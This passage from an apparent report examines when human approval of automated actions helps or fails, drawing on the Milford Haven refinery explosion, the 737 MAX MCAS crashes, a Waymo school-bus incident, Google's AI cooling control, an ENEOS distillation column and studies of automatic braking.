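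Pumps kept filling the vessel. The liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system into a drum meant to keep liquid out of the flare, where refineries burn off waste gas. When the drum filled, liquid entered a pipe built for gas and broke it. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries, and many more would probably have been hurt on a working day.

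By then, staff had faced "a barrage of alarms" for five hours, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* HSE's 1997 report on the explosion records 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, an average of one every 2.4 seconds, for two operators. Even if the operators had divided the alarms perfectly, each would have had less than 5 seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and respond.

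Engineers commonly define an alarm flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one operator. Floods happen because a single fault disturbs the equipment connected to it. When a vessel's outlet is blocked, its level and pressure rise, flows downstream fall, and each of these changes can set off several alarms. As a result, operators receive the most alarms during a fault, when they have little time to read them.

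Alarm priorities are supposed to help operators choose which alarms to deal with first, but at Milford Haven 87 percent of the 2,040 alarms were high priority, so an operator who dealt with only those would have saved very little time.

Besides the number of alarms, the operators' screens were a problem. They showed parts of the process in detail but gave no overview, so no screen made it obvious that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving. HSE recommended that displays include a balance of what goes into a unit and what comes out, and that operators know how to calculate one themselves. This simple calculation could have exposed the false valve reading because it uses flow measurements, which were independent of the valve's indicator and came from instruments the plant already had.

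HSE also found that staff had tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Unlike the Patriot crew, they had a safe option that did not depend on a correct diagnosis. Operators can shut down a unit that has behaved strangely for hours even if they don't know which valve is stuck. But a shutdown costs money, restarting has its own dangers, and operators may be tempted to fix one more thing first each time a new alarm sounds. A rule agreed beforehand, such as shutting down if a vessel's level remains unexplained for 20 minutes, would spare them from weighing this during the emergency.

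According to EEMUA's 1999 guidance on alarms, operators should be able to manage up to 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes after a major upset, but more than 100 is excessive and they will probably stop using the alarm system. At Milford Haven, the rate was about 250 alarms per 10 minutes.

Plants can reduce alarm floods by removing alarms that require no action, or by using software to hide alarms that only follow from another alarm. But if the software treats a rising level as a harmless effect of another fault, it may hide the one alarm operators need to act on.

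The operators at Milford Haven worked without a program that proposed actions for their approval. Such a program would probably make more proposals during a plant upset, when alarms already take up operators' attention.

### The 737 MAX and the pilot in the safety case

On Boeing's 737 MAX, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' approval. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. MCAS measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air with one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

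If the angle-of-attack sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about 9 seconds. The pilots could stop and reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released it. They had to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two other switches to end the cycle.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a Lion Air flight off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, crashed and killed 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down, soon after takeoff. The Lion Air captain countered the software more than 20 times before handing the controls to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft then dived into the sea.

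In its safety assessment, Boeing gave pilots the sort of credit that Chambers gave the operator of the petrol tank. Its engineers assumed that a crew would recognise the unwanted movement and respond correctly within about 4 seconds, as they would to any fault that made the stabiliser run away. They therefore classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". A single fault must not be able to cause a catastrophic failure, but the lower classification allowed a design that relied on one sensor.

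The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator, but only with the stabiliser moving by itself. In a real aircraft, a sensor failure also shakes the captain's control column to warn of a stall, and triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had to identify the stabiliser problem amid all these warnings. Boeing had also left MCAS out of pilots' manuals until after the first crash.

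There was evidence before either crash that pilots might take longer than the assumed 4 seconds to respond. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. MCAS moves the stabiliser by about 1 degree in 4 seconds and by the full 2.5 degrees in 10.

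The Ethiopian crew turned off the stabiliser's electric motor, following the instructions Boeing issued after the first crash. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's final report concentrated on MCAS, but the NTSB and its French counterpart objected that it gave too little attention to the crew's handling of the aircraft, including their failure to reduce engine power. A well-trained crew might have saved the aircraft, but Boeing should not have relied so heavily on a safeguard that works only with an unusually good crew.

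When the US aviation regulator let the MAX fly again in 2020, it required changes to the aircraft as well as new pilot training, including simulator practice. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Most of the improvement comes from changes to the aircraft that make pilots less likely to have to correct it and give them more time if they do.

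### A wrong answer in Austin

The last case involves a system similar to the robots that request help when they are unsure. Waymo runs driverless taxis. When a car can't interpret something it encounters, it may send a query to a person elsewhere, which is called remote assistance. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one such query.

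At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on a five-lane road in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop on a road like this. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to an agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle overtook the Waymo and passed the bus. The agent then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

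Five of the six vehicles apparently had human drivers, who could see the bus for themselves and had no agent to mislead them. The Waymo behaved better than any of them until it received the agent's answer. This makes it hard to argue from this case that a person in the driving seat would have been safer, though it doesn't make the answer harmless.

The NTSB has not yet published what the agent saw on the screen, how long the answer took or why it was wrong. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing vehicles prompted the car to query the agent, but the NTSB's account gives only the order of events. The agent may have seen a poor image, been in a hurry, or taken the moving traffic as a sign that the bus had finished loading. Each explanation would call for a different remedy.

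The car could have waited safely, so a wrong "yes" would have delayed it by perhaps a minute. The wrong "no" sent it past a bus that was loading children. When one error is so much worse than the other, a designer can treat the answers differently, for example by accepting one agent's "yes" but requiring a second agent to confirm a "no". KnowNo counts all failures equally, which would be a poor fit here.

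### Two causes of the same mistake

Waymo's cars had already been passing school buses for a different reason that involved no agent. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

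Waymo installed a software fix in all the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 of them. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the new software handled these situations better than human drivers do. The school district, Austin ISD, was not reassured, because it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, and five of them came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

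Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, since Waymo finished installing it only on 17 November. The January incident is harder to explain that way. Software that always judged correctly whether it was blocking a bus could still pass one after an agent's wrong answer, so correcting the software did not remove this source of error.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools while students were arriving and leaving, but Waymo refused. The NTSB has since added an incident on 25 March 2026 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). The agency has given only a preliminary account of 12 January and hasn't determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, who researches driverless car safety, says he expects the final report to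 take 12 to 24 months.

In November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry will examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents, most of which happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential and that opening the inquiry isn't a finding that the correction failed. Until NHTSA publishes the causes, outsiders can't tell how many of these incidents followed an agent's answer and how many the software caused alone.

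Waymo says it has received no citations involving school buses since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices and pursues it, and schools were closed for part of that time.

### Which remedy would have helped

The same weaknesses turn up in refineries, aircraft and missile batteries, but no single remedy would have prevented all the accidents. The table gives a judgement for each accident and leaves out the Petrov case, in which the human check worked.

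| Case | More time | Independent information | Fewer prompts | A realistic test beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tornado, 2003 | Probably | Yes | No, one icon was enough | Probably |
| Milford Haven, 1994 | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Perhaps | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Austin, 2026 | Unknown | Perhaps | Unknown | Perhaps |

Giving a person more time to check helps only if new evidence arrives in that time or the person can use the time to look for it. A longer wait would have allowed Patriot's computer to detect the Tornado's change of course. At Milford Haven, the operators had five hours, but in that time they received mainly more alarms.

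Independent information has the strongest record. It existed in these cases, but the crews and operators mostly didn't have it on their screens. Each 737 MAX had a second sensor, the refinery had flow meters, and other units in Kuwait knew about the returning Tornado. Supplying the information would have meant connecting or displaying existing sources, which is usually easier than making people more vigilant. In Austin, a live view from the bus's cameras might have helped the agent, but only if a poor view caused the mistake.

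A realistic test would probably have exposed several of the other weaknesses before anyone died. Boeing could have run its simulator with the false stall warning switched on. The Army could have included a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder in a Patriot crew's exercise, and a refinery can count how many alarms a simulated lightning strike produces. These organisations trained people or tested equipment, but left out the condition under which the person later failed. Their engineers and instructors presumably were not trying to make the design look good. When testing whether a pilot can correct a moving stabiliser, it is easy to forget that the fault will also trigger other warnings.

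People who expect a test, like the nuclear crews in their simulator, may do better in it than on an ordinary day. But if they fail a drill even when they expect it, that failure is still clear evidence of a problem.

### The refusals that nobody investigates

Accident reports make human checks look worse than they are, because investigators usually start work only after a check has failed. Suppose two plants each receive 100 dangerous proposals from a machine, and reviewers refuse 90 at the first plant and 10 at the second. Accident reports from both plants would usually leave out the refusals.

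| | First plant | Second plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous proposals | 100 | 100 |
| Refused, with no accident | 90 | 10 |
| Accepted, with an accident and a report | 10 | 90 |
| Reports in which the reviewer failed | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 |

Every report from either plant describes a reviewer who failed. Someone who read ten reports from each would learn how reviewers fail, but not that the first plant's reviewers were nine times as good at refusing dangerous proposals. Working that out requires knowing how many dangerous proposals there were, which accident files don't record.

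The cameras on Austin's school buses likewise capture only vehicles that fail to stop, so they recorded the Waymo whose agent answered wrongly. They would not normally record a Waymo that stayed put because its agent correctly answered "yes" to the same question. Similarly, the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was investigated at length, while safety drivers who brake in time rarely appear outside a company's own records.

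Cases where a reviewer wrongly blocks an action are even harder to find. If an agent wrongly tells a car to wait, the passenger arrives a little late and nobody opens an inquiry. Accident files therefore understate both the harm reviewers prevent and the problems they cause by blocking good actions.

Hindsight also distorts what investigations show about human checks. An investigator of the Milford Haven accident knows which vessel overflowed and can search the 275 alarms for the ones that mattered, whereas the operators had to pick them out without knowing what would happen. An operator's failure to notice something that looks obvious in a report may therefore be weak evidence of how well another person would have done.

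The successes that do become famous aren't typical either. People remember Petrov because a wrong decision might have led to nuclear war, and because he and his general eventually talked about it. An operator who declines to open a steam valve gets no such attention. No one can tell from Petrov's single decision, which may have been lucky, how often officers in his position would have been right.

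Aviation tries to fill the gap with reports of events that did no damage. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, controllers and others about mistakes and close calls. These reports show how people recovered from problems that never became accidents. But people choose whether to send them, so the reports still can't be used to calculate the share of errors that crews catch.

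The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew recovered the same aircraft from the same sensor fault. They were flying from Bali to Jakarta with an extra pilot in the cockpit when MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. After a few minutes they turned off the stabiliser's electric motor and flew the rest of the way by hand. In the maintenance log, the captain noted warnings about airspeed and altitude but didn't mention the shaking control column or switching off the motor. Engineers worked on the symptoms in the log and returned the aircraft to service, and the next crew took off without knowing how the previous one had regained control.

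## Operating records of systems that moved from advice to direct control

Operating records cover every day a machine ran, including the days when nothing went wrong, which accident files leave out. Some companies had people approve a machine's proposals for months or years before letting it act without approval, and their records show how the equipment performed afterwards. However, most of the figures come from the companies that own or sell these systems, and the figures usually measure energy or output instead of accidents.

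### Google's data centres

The servers in a data centre turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove. In 2016 Google and its AI company, DeepMind, built a system that recommended more efficient settings for this equipment. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the AI then took direct control of cooling in several data centres.

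The operators suggested the move to direct control. They had learned useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The direct-control system chooses new settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Reviewing each set for two minutes would take an operator more than nine and a half hours a day. So Google removed the approval step mainly to save work. Gamble and Gao don't claim that operators had been approving bad settings, or that the AI was safer without them.

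Each five-minute cycle has four steps.

1. Thousands of sensors send their readings to the AI, which runs in the cloud.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The AI discards settings that it has little confidence in or that break the operators' limits, and picks the most efficient of the rest.
4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen settings against a separate set of limits, then carries them out.

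People still decide what the AI may do, but they do so in advance by setting limits. Google lists eight safeguards, which the table sorts by when they take effect.

| Safeguard | When it takes effect |
| --- | --- |
| The AI estimates its uncertainty and discards doubtful actions | Before an action |
| The AI and the local controller each check actions against limits | Before an action |
| The AI and the equipment stay in constant communication | Throughout |
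| Software monitors whether the AI has broken a limit | During and after an action |
| The system switches to a neutral state if it has | After an action |
| Control passes over smoothly, without sudden changes | After an action |
| Conventional rules run the cooling when the AI is off | After an action |
| Operators can override the AI or switch it off | At any time |

Only the uncertainty estimate and the double check of limits stop a bad action before it happens, as human approval did. Most of the other safeguards limit how long a bad action lasts. That is enough for many cooling decisions, because a slightly wrong setting warms the water a little and the AI chooses again five minutes later. It would not be enough for a Patriot battery, where a wrong launch can kill people before anyone can correct it.

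Neither check can do everything a good reviewer could. The limits allow any setting within them, including a wasteful or badly timed one. The uncertainty estimate resembles KnowNo's confidence threshold, but the cooling system discards doubtful actions, while KnowNo's robot asks a person about them. If the AI and the local controller rely on the same thermometer and it sticks, both checks could fail.

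Operators now also have to remember to switch the AI off or tighten its limits when, for example, a technician is about to open a pump and no sensor records it. When operators carried out each recommendation themselves, a recommendation about that pump would have reminded them.

### Why energy savings don't show safety

According to Gamble and Gao, when the AI first took control it cooled the data centres 12 percent more efficiently than before, and nine months later about 30 percent more efficiently. These are Google's own figures, and they cover only the energy used for cooling. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. They don't compare the AI with operators following the same AI's advice, so the figures don't show how much of the saving came from removing the person.

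Gamble and Gao describe the system as safe and dependable, but they don't report how often the AI broke a limit, how often the conventional rules had to take over, or whether any servers overheated. They also don't give the same figures for the years when operators vetted each change. Showing what happened to the risk of a failure would require both sets of figures.

Energy use can improve while safety gets worse. A cooling plant saves electricity by running closer to the highest temperature the servers tolerate, but the operators then have less time to act when a chiller fails. For this reason, Google kept the AI within a narrow range and gave up some energy savings. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Each widening affects every later action, so it probably deserves more careful human review than any single setting.

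Some of the savings came from actions that reviewers might have refused. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator, was amazed that the AI had learned to use winter weather to make the cooling water colder than normal, which reduced the energy needed. An operator can't easily tell whether an unfamiliar proposal is clever or mistaken, and the cautious choice is to reject it. Direct control let the AI try such actions within limits, and the energy meters showed whether they worked.

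### A distillation column in Japan

The steam-valve example closely resembles a case at a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where one distillation column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Conventional controllers couldn't keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, handed control of valves to an AI from the automation company Yokogawa, which sponsored the article. Engineers first trained the AI on a simulator they had built from plant data. If they couldn't explain its behaviour, or its energy benefit was unclear, they trained it further. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into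 the control system. The AI began moving the valves itself only after this period.

The AI controlled the column for 840 hours in a 35-day trial in January and February 2022. No operator took over and the column made no substandard product, according to Control Global. JPT's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls Plant for 35 Days* reports that the plant, then owned by the chemical company JSR, shipped what the column produced. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for about a year, while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March that ENEOS Materials had officially adopted the AI, which the companies credited with using 40 percent less steam than manual control.

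Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said at Yokogawa's own conference that by 2026 the AI had run the column for more than four years, including regular shutdowns, without any problems related to the model. This record and the steam saving are both company claims, and neither company reports how many near misses occurred or how many recommendations operators refused during the six-month review.

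Even if the record is exactly as Sakura describes it, four years at one column can't show that dangerous faults are very rare. If such faults happen at random, the chance of seeing none is:

chance of no fault = e^(−faults per year × years)

If a fault occurred once every 16 months on average, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of four years without one. The four-year record is therefore fairly good evidence against more frequent faults, but it barely helps engineers distinguish a fault that occurs every 10 years from one that occurs every 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below once in 1,000 years, they would need about 3,000 years of fault-free operation, for example from 300 similar columns over 10 years.

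The plant doesn't have to rely on the AI's operating record alone, because the AI model "was never the only safety barrier", according to Sakura. The plant gave the AI fixed limits and kept its existing alarms and interlocks.

Like the crew at Chambers's petrol tank, the operators who adjusted the column by hand could start an accident, while separate safeguards could stop it. Replacing their adjustments with the AI's changed how often something goes wrong at the start but left most of the safeguards in place. Operators adjusting two valves every 15 minutes would make about 70,000 adjustments a year. At the error rate of 0.0008 that Bridges's consultancy uses for well-practised tasks, they would get about 56 of these wrong, most of them harmlessly. An AI could plausibly do better. Yokogawa says the AI helped to prevent human error and improved safety by reducing the operators' workload and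 stress, but gives no figures for errors or incidents.

Switching the AI off may be difficult where operators have to replace it. At Google, conventional rules take over the cooling automatically, but at Yokkaichi, conventional control had needed a person at the valves every 15 minutes. Operators there would presumably have to do that again, after years with little practice. ENEOS also cites the retirement of experienced staff as a reason for automating. When they leave, the plant has fewer people who ever learned to run the column by hand, as Bainbridge warned.

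### Collision warnings and automatic brakes

Cars offer the clearest comparison between machines that advise and machines that act. Some cars only warn the driver of an imminent collision, while others also brake if the driver doesn't respond. Researchers can use police reports on thousands of crashes to compare how often each kind hits the vehicle in front.

*Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared cars that had these optional systems with the same models without them in 22 states. Cicchino did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, made a larger comparison for a partnership of carmakers and the US government, using data for 47 million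 vehicles. The table shows how many fewer rear-end crashes the equipped cars caused.

| | Warning alone | Warning and automatic braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cicchino, all crashes | 27% fewer | 50% fewer |
| Cicchino, crashes with injuries | 20% fewer | 56% fewer |
| Aukema and colleagues, all crashes | 16% fewer | 49% fewer |
| Aukema and colleagues, crashes with injuries | 19% fewer | 53% fewer |

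Based on the larger study's figures, cars that would cause 100 rear-end crashes with neither system would cause 84 with a warning alone and 51 with both a warning and automatic braking. Adding automatic braking therefore prevents about 39 percent of the crashes that remain after a warning.

Reaction time explains much of the difference. At 50 miles an hour, a driver who takes a second and a half to react to a warning travels about 34 metres before touching the brake, and some drivers don't react at all.

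PARTS's newest estimates, in *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), cover 98 million vehicles. Automatic braking again reduced rear-end crashes by 49 percent, and the effect grew from about 46 percent for 2015–2017 models to 52 percent for 2021–2023 models. It reduced crashes that killed or seriously injured someone by 42 percent. The study has no estimate for warnings alone, because too few new cars now have a warning without automatic braking.

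This comparison doesn't quite test the removal of a reviewer, because a collision warning is more like a refinery alarm than a proposal that waits for approval, and the driver can brake before the machine does. The studies show that having a machine act helps when a person is too slow, but not that drivers contribute nothing.

Heavy trucks are an exception to the pattern, because automatic braking did no better than warnings alone. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) covers 62 trucking companies and more than 2 billion miles. Trucks with only a warning had 44 percent fewer rear-end crashes than trucks with neither system, and trucks with automatic brakes had 41 percent fewer. IIHS hadn't expected this, and suggests that it may reflect the drivers or differences between the systems each company bought. Professional drivers may respond to warnings more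 reliably, in which case the benefit of moving from advice to direct control would depend a good deal on the operator.

### The costs of braking without permission

In Cicchino's study, cars with a warning and automatic brakes were rear-ended 20 percent more often than cars with neither, perhaps because they braked harder than the drivers behind expected. Cars with only a warning were rear-ended 13 percent less often than cars with neither.

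If a car normally hits the vehicle in front as often as it is hit from behind, Cicchino's figures imply that cars with automatic brakes have 15 percent fewer rear-end crashes overall, and cars with only a warning have 20 percent fewer. This rough estimate counts minor and severe crashes equally. The increase in being hit from behind should shrink as more of the cars behind get automatic brakes, and it isn't inevitable. Some Volvos in the study had automatic brakes that worked only at low speeds and gave no warning first. They hit vehicles in front 43 percent less often and were hit from behind 12 percent less often.

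The larger studies can't detect whether automatic brakes cause a car to be hit from behind more often. They lack mileage figures, so they use those crashes as a stand-in for how much each car is driven, on the assumption that a car's equipment doesn't affect them. PARTS cites comparisons with actual mileage that support this assumption. If Cicchino's figures for being hit from behind applied to Aukema's cars, automatic brakes would reduce the crashes they are designed to prevent by about 39 percent instead of 49, and a warning alone would reduce them by about 27 percent instead of 16. Automatic brakes would still prevent more of these crashes than a warning alone, but by a smaller margin.

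Automatic emergency braking also sometimes stops cars when there is no hazard. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) opened a further stage of an investigation into about 295,000 Hondas after 475 reports of possible false braking, three of which alleged a crash. That is about one report for every 620 cars, though many drivers who experience false braking probably never report it. Requiring the driver to approve each stop would prevent most of these errors, but it would also remove most of the benefit of automatic braking.

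Carmakers have largely accepted that trade. They now fit automatic brakes to at least 95 percent of their new American vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, fulfilling a voluntary 2016 pledge, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026), NHTSA proposes to give the major carmakers until September 2031 to meet a stricter standard, because current systems don't reliably avoid collisions at high speed or in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking.

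### Steering, and drivers who stop watching

Lane systems show a smaller benefit from direct action. PARTS found that a warning alone didn't significantly reduce crashes in which a car left the road, while a warning combined with automatic steering corrections reduced them by about 5 percent. *Advanced driver assistance*, an IIHS overview by Mueller, reports that other studies have found some benefit from lane warnings. But many drivers who drift out of their lane are asleep or otherwise unable to respond.

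Drivers also switch the warnings off. Researchers who checked cars at dealerships in 2023 found automatic brakes active in 93 percent of them. Among cars with a lane warning but no steering correction, only 57 percent had the warning on. Safeguards that rely on a person's attention work only if the person tolerates them, so refinery operators who get too many approval requests may also look for a way to silence the requests.

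Partial automation, which steers and controls speed for long periods while the driver watches the road, doesn't seem to give drivers the same benefit as automatic braking. IIHS compared cars that had it with cars from the same makers that had only crash-avoidance features, and Mueller reports no further reduction in crashes. Automatic brakes leave the driver in charge and act for a second or two when something has gone wrong, while partial automation leaves the driver little to do except notice the machine's mistakes. People often did this badly in Parasuraman's experiment.

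### Laboratories that judge their own results

It is soon clear whether a car has hit something, and a meter measures how much energy a cooling plant uses. In some laboratories, however, AI chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and software must also judge whether they worked.

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes powdered inorganic materials. Researchers gave it a list of compounds calculated to be stable. Its software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an instrument recorded how the product scattered X-rays. Another program identified the product from this pattern. If there was too little of the target compound, the software tried another recipe. In 2023 the developers reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described them as new.

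Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists examined the X-ray data themselves and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. In the predicted crystals, each metal has its own positions, but in the known compounds different metals share positions at random. The two structures can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and the automated analysis didn't establish which one the robots had made. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

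The robots handled the powders and furnaces for 17 days, and that work was not in dispute. Nobody needed to approve each heating step, because a failed sample is a minor loss. Human review would have been most useful just before the team announced new materials. An experienced chemist could have examined 41 patterns in a few days and checked whether a known compound explained each one.

*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a newer system that plans experiments and writes up the results, though it works in software, without robots. Its designers argue that full automation lowers quality where expert judgement matters, while approving every step wastes the time that automation saves. Researchers can choose among seven arrangements, including one with no human input, one that requires approval at every stage, and one that pauses only for the choice of literature, the experimental design and a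 final quality check. A chemist's review of A-Lab's results would have been a final quality check of this kind.

The system can also pause more often at stages where the researcher frequently overrules it, and less often where the researcher nearly always approves. This saves time if the researcher approves because the work is good. But a tired researcher who approves everything produces the same record, so the software would pause less often at the stages where review had already stopped working.

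### When engineers would stop approving each action

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. Most worked on software, but some came from telecoms, defence, cars and underwater vehicles. Nearly all treated human approval as the normal arrangement for now, and many expected to move towards monitoring the systems, with the power to intervene, as they gained confidence.

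A consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry said, "I think humans need to always be in the loop at the start," and that engineers could then "incrementally release the human" as the system proved reliable. ENEOS followed much the same sequence with its column.

The consultant also described engineers who gave a vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. In a later test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its automatic kill switch stopped it. The consultant blamed the missing tests, not the autonomy. A good record applies only to the version of the machine that was running and the tasks it was doing at the time. Waymo's cars had likewise driven for years before an August 2025 software release led some of them to pass stopped school buses.

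How soon people can see the results also matters. One interviewee develops software that assigns airline crews to flights. AI is most useful there when crews must be reassigned during a disruption, because planners see within seconds whether a solution works. It is least useful for monthly plans, whose results take weeks to appear. Bosch and colleagues conclude that judging a system by its results works poorly when failures are silent or a single bad output would be catastrophic.

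An architect of driver-assistance systems aims for one failure in 100 million hours, and thinks engineers don't yet have the methods to show that an AI system meets that target. By the earlier formula, a company would need about 300 million hours without a failure to show this. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, would take about eight years to reach that total, and a significant software update would arguably restart the count.

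A telecoms architect wanted one AI system to write the code and another to write the guardrails that check it, for the same reason that programmers shouldn't be the only people to test their own work. "Otherwise you test what you implemented and not what you should," the architect said. An automatic check that replaces a human reviewer needs to be as independent as the reviewer was.

Bosch and colleagues hypothesise that an organisation takes on too much risk if it gives an AI more authority than its tests, limits and supervision can support, and wastes effort if its precautions go far beyond what that authority requires. They have left this for others to test. Their interviews cover what 18 hand-picked people believe and expect, not how many accidents followed when organisations loosened approval requirements.

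Larger studies of software developers had similar results. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), developers gave 1,535 responses about how much autonomy they would accept from AI in particular tasks. In 74 percent of responses, they required their approval before the AI's work took effect. In 10 percent they accepted a system that acts unless someone vetoes it, and in 16 percent they accepted full automation. The developers were describing what they would allow, and they can often undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version of a program, whereas an industrial operator can't undo a ruptured pipe.

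*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines how people set up AI agents that repeat a programming task until it is finished. Human approval appears in 36 percent of the public examples it examined, mostly for actions that destroy something, spend money, or affect live or outside systems. It argues for requiring approval for irreversible actions rather than routine ones.

### Where removing approval has gone well

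The table compares the physical cases by the features that seem to matter most. The entries are judgements. "Independent" means the measurement doesn't depend on the AI's own assessment of its work.

| Case | Time before harm | Can people undo a bad action? | Limits on the AI | Independent measure of results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google cooling | Usually minutes | Usually | Set by operators, checked twice | Energy meters |
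| ENEOS column | Usually minutes | Usually | Fixed limits and interlocks | Steam use and product tests |
| Automatic brakes | A second or two | Partly, by releasing the brakes | Brief braking only | Crash reports |
| A-Lab | None for most samples | Yes, by repeating the experiment | A list of targets | Too weak until chemists checked |

The case for direct control is stronger when a process is very fast or very slow. A car may hit something before the driver can approve an action, so waiting for approval is itself dangerous. A cooling plant usually drifts slowly enough that software or an operator can correct a bad setting afterwards, so approval adds little. Human review is most useful between these extremes, when there is time to check an action but no way to undo it. For example, an operator may have ten minutes to confirm which tank a ship's petrol should go into, but a mistake cannot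 be reversed once the petrol has overflowed and caught fire.

Whether a mistake can be reversed also depends on how far the AI can move the equipment. A small change to a steam valve is easy to undo, but a large one may spoil the product before anyone reacts. Limits that keep each change small therefore make direct control safer, even if the AI makes just as many mistakes. Google's narrow operating range had this effect, and so would a rule limiting each move of the column's steam valve to 2 percent.

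Measuring the right things makes it possible to notice when removing human approval was a mistake. Google and ENEOS measured energy well, but the only large record of accidents comes from cars. A plant that removes approval could count broken limits, operator takeovers and emergency shutdowns in the months before the change and afterward. If takeovers fall to zero, the plant should also check whether operators are still monitoring the system.

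People kept a role in all of these systems. Google's operators set the limits, ENEOS's engineers approved the model after six months of supervised use, and drivers still operate their vehicles. These records support removing human approval of individual actions after a period of review, but they provide little evidence about machines that never went through such a period.

Companies also chose which systems to automate and which results to publish. ENEOS looked for a process with a clear goal and useful data, where frequent adjustments left room for improvement. A plant that tried direct control and went back to manual control would have had no reason to present its results at a vendor's conference. Published operating records therefore probably make direct control look better than it is, much as accident files make reviewers look worse than they are.

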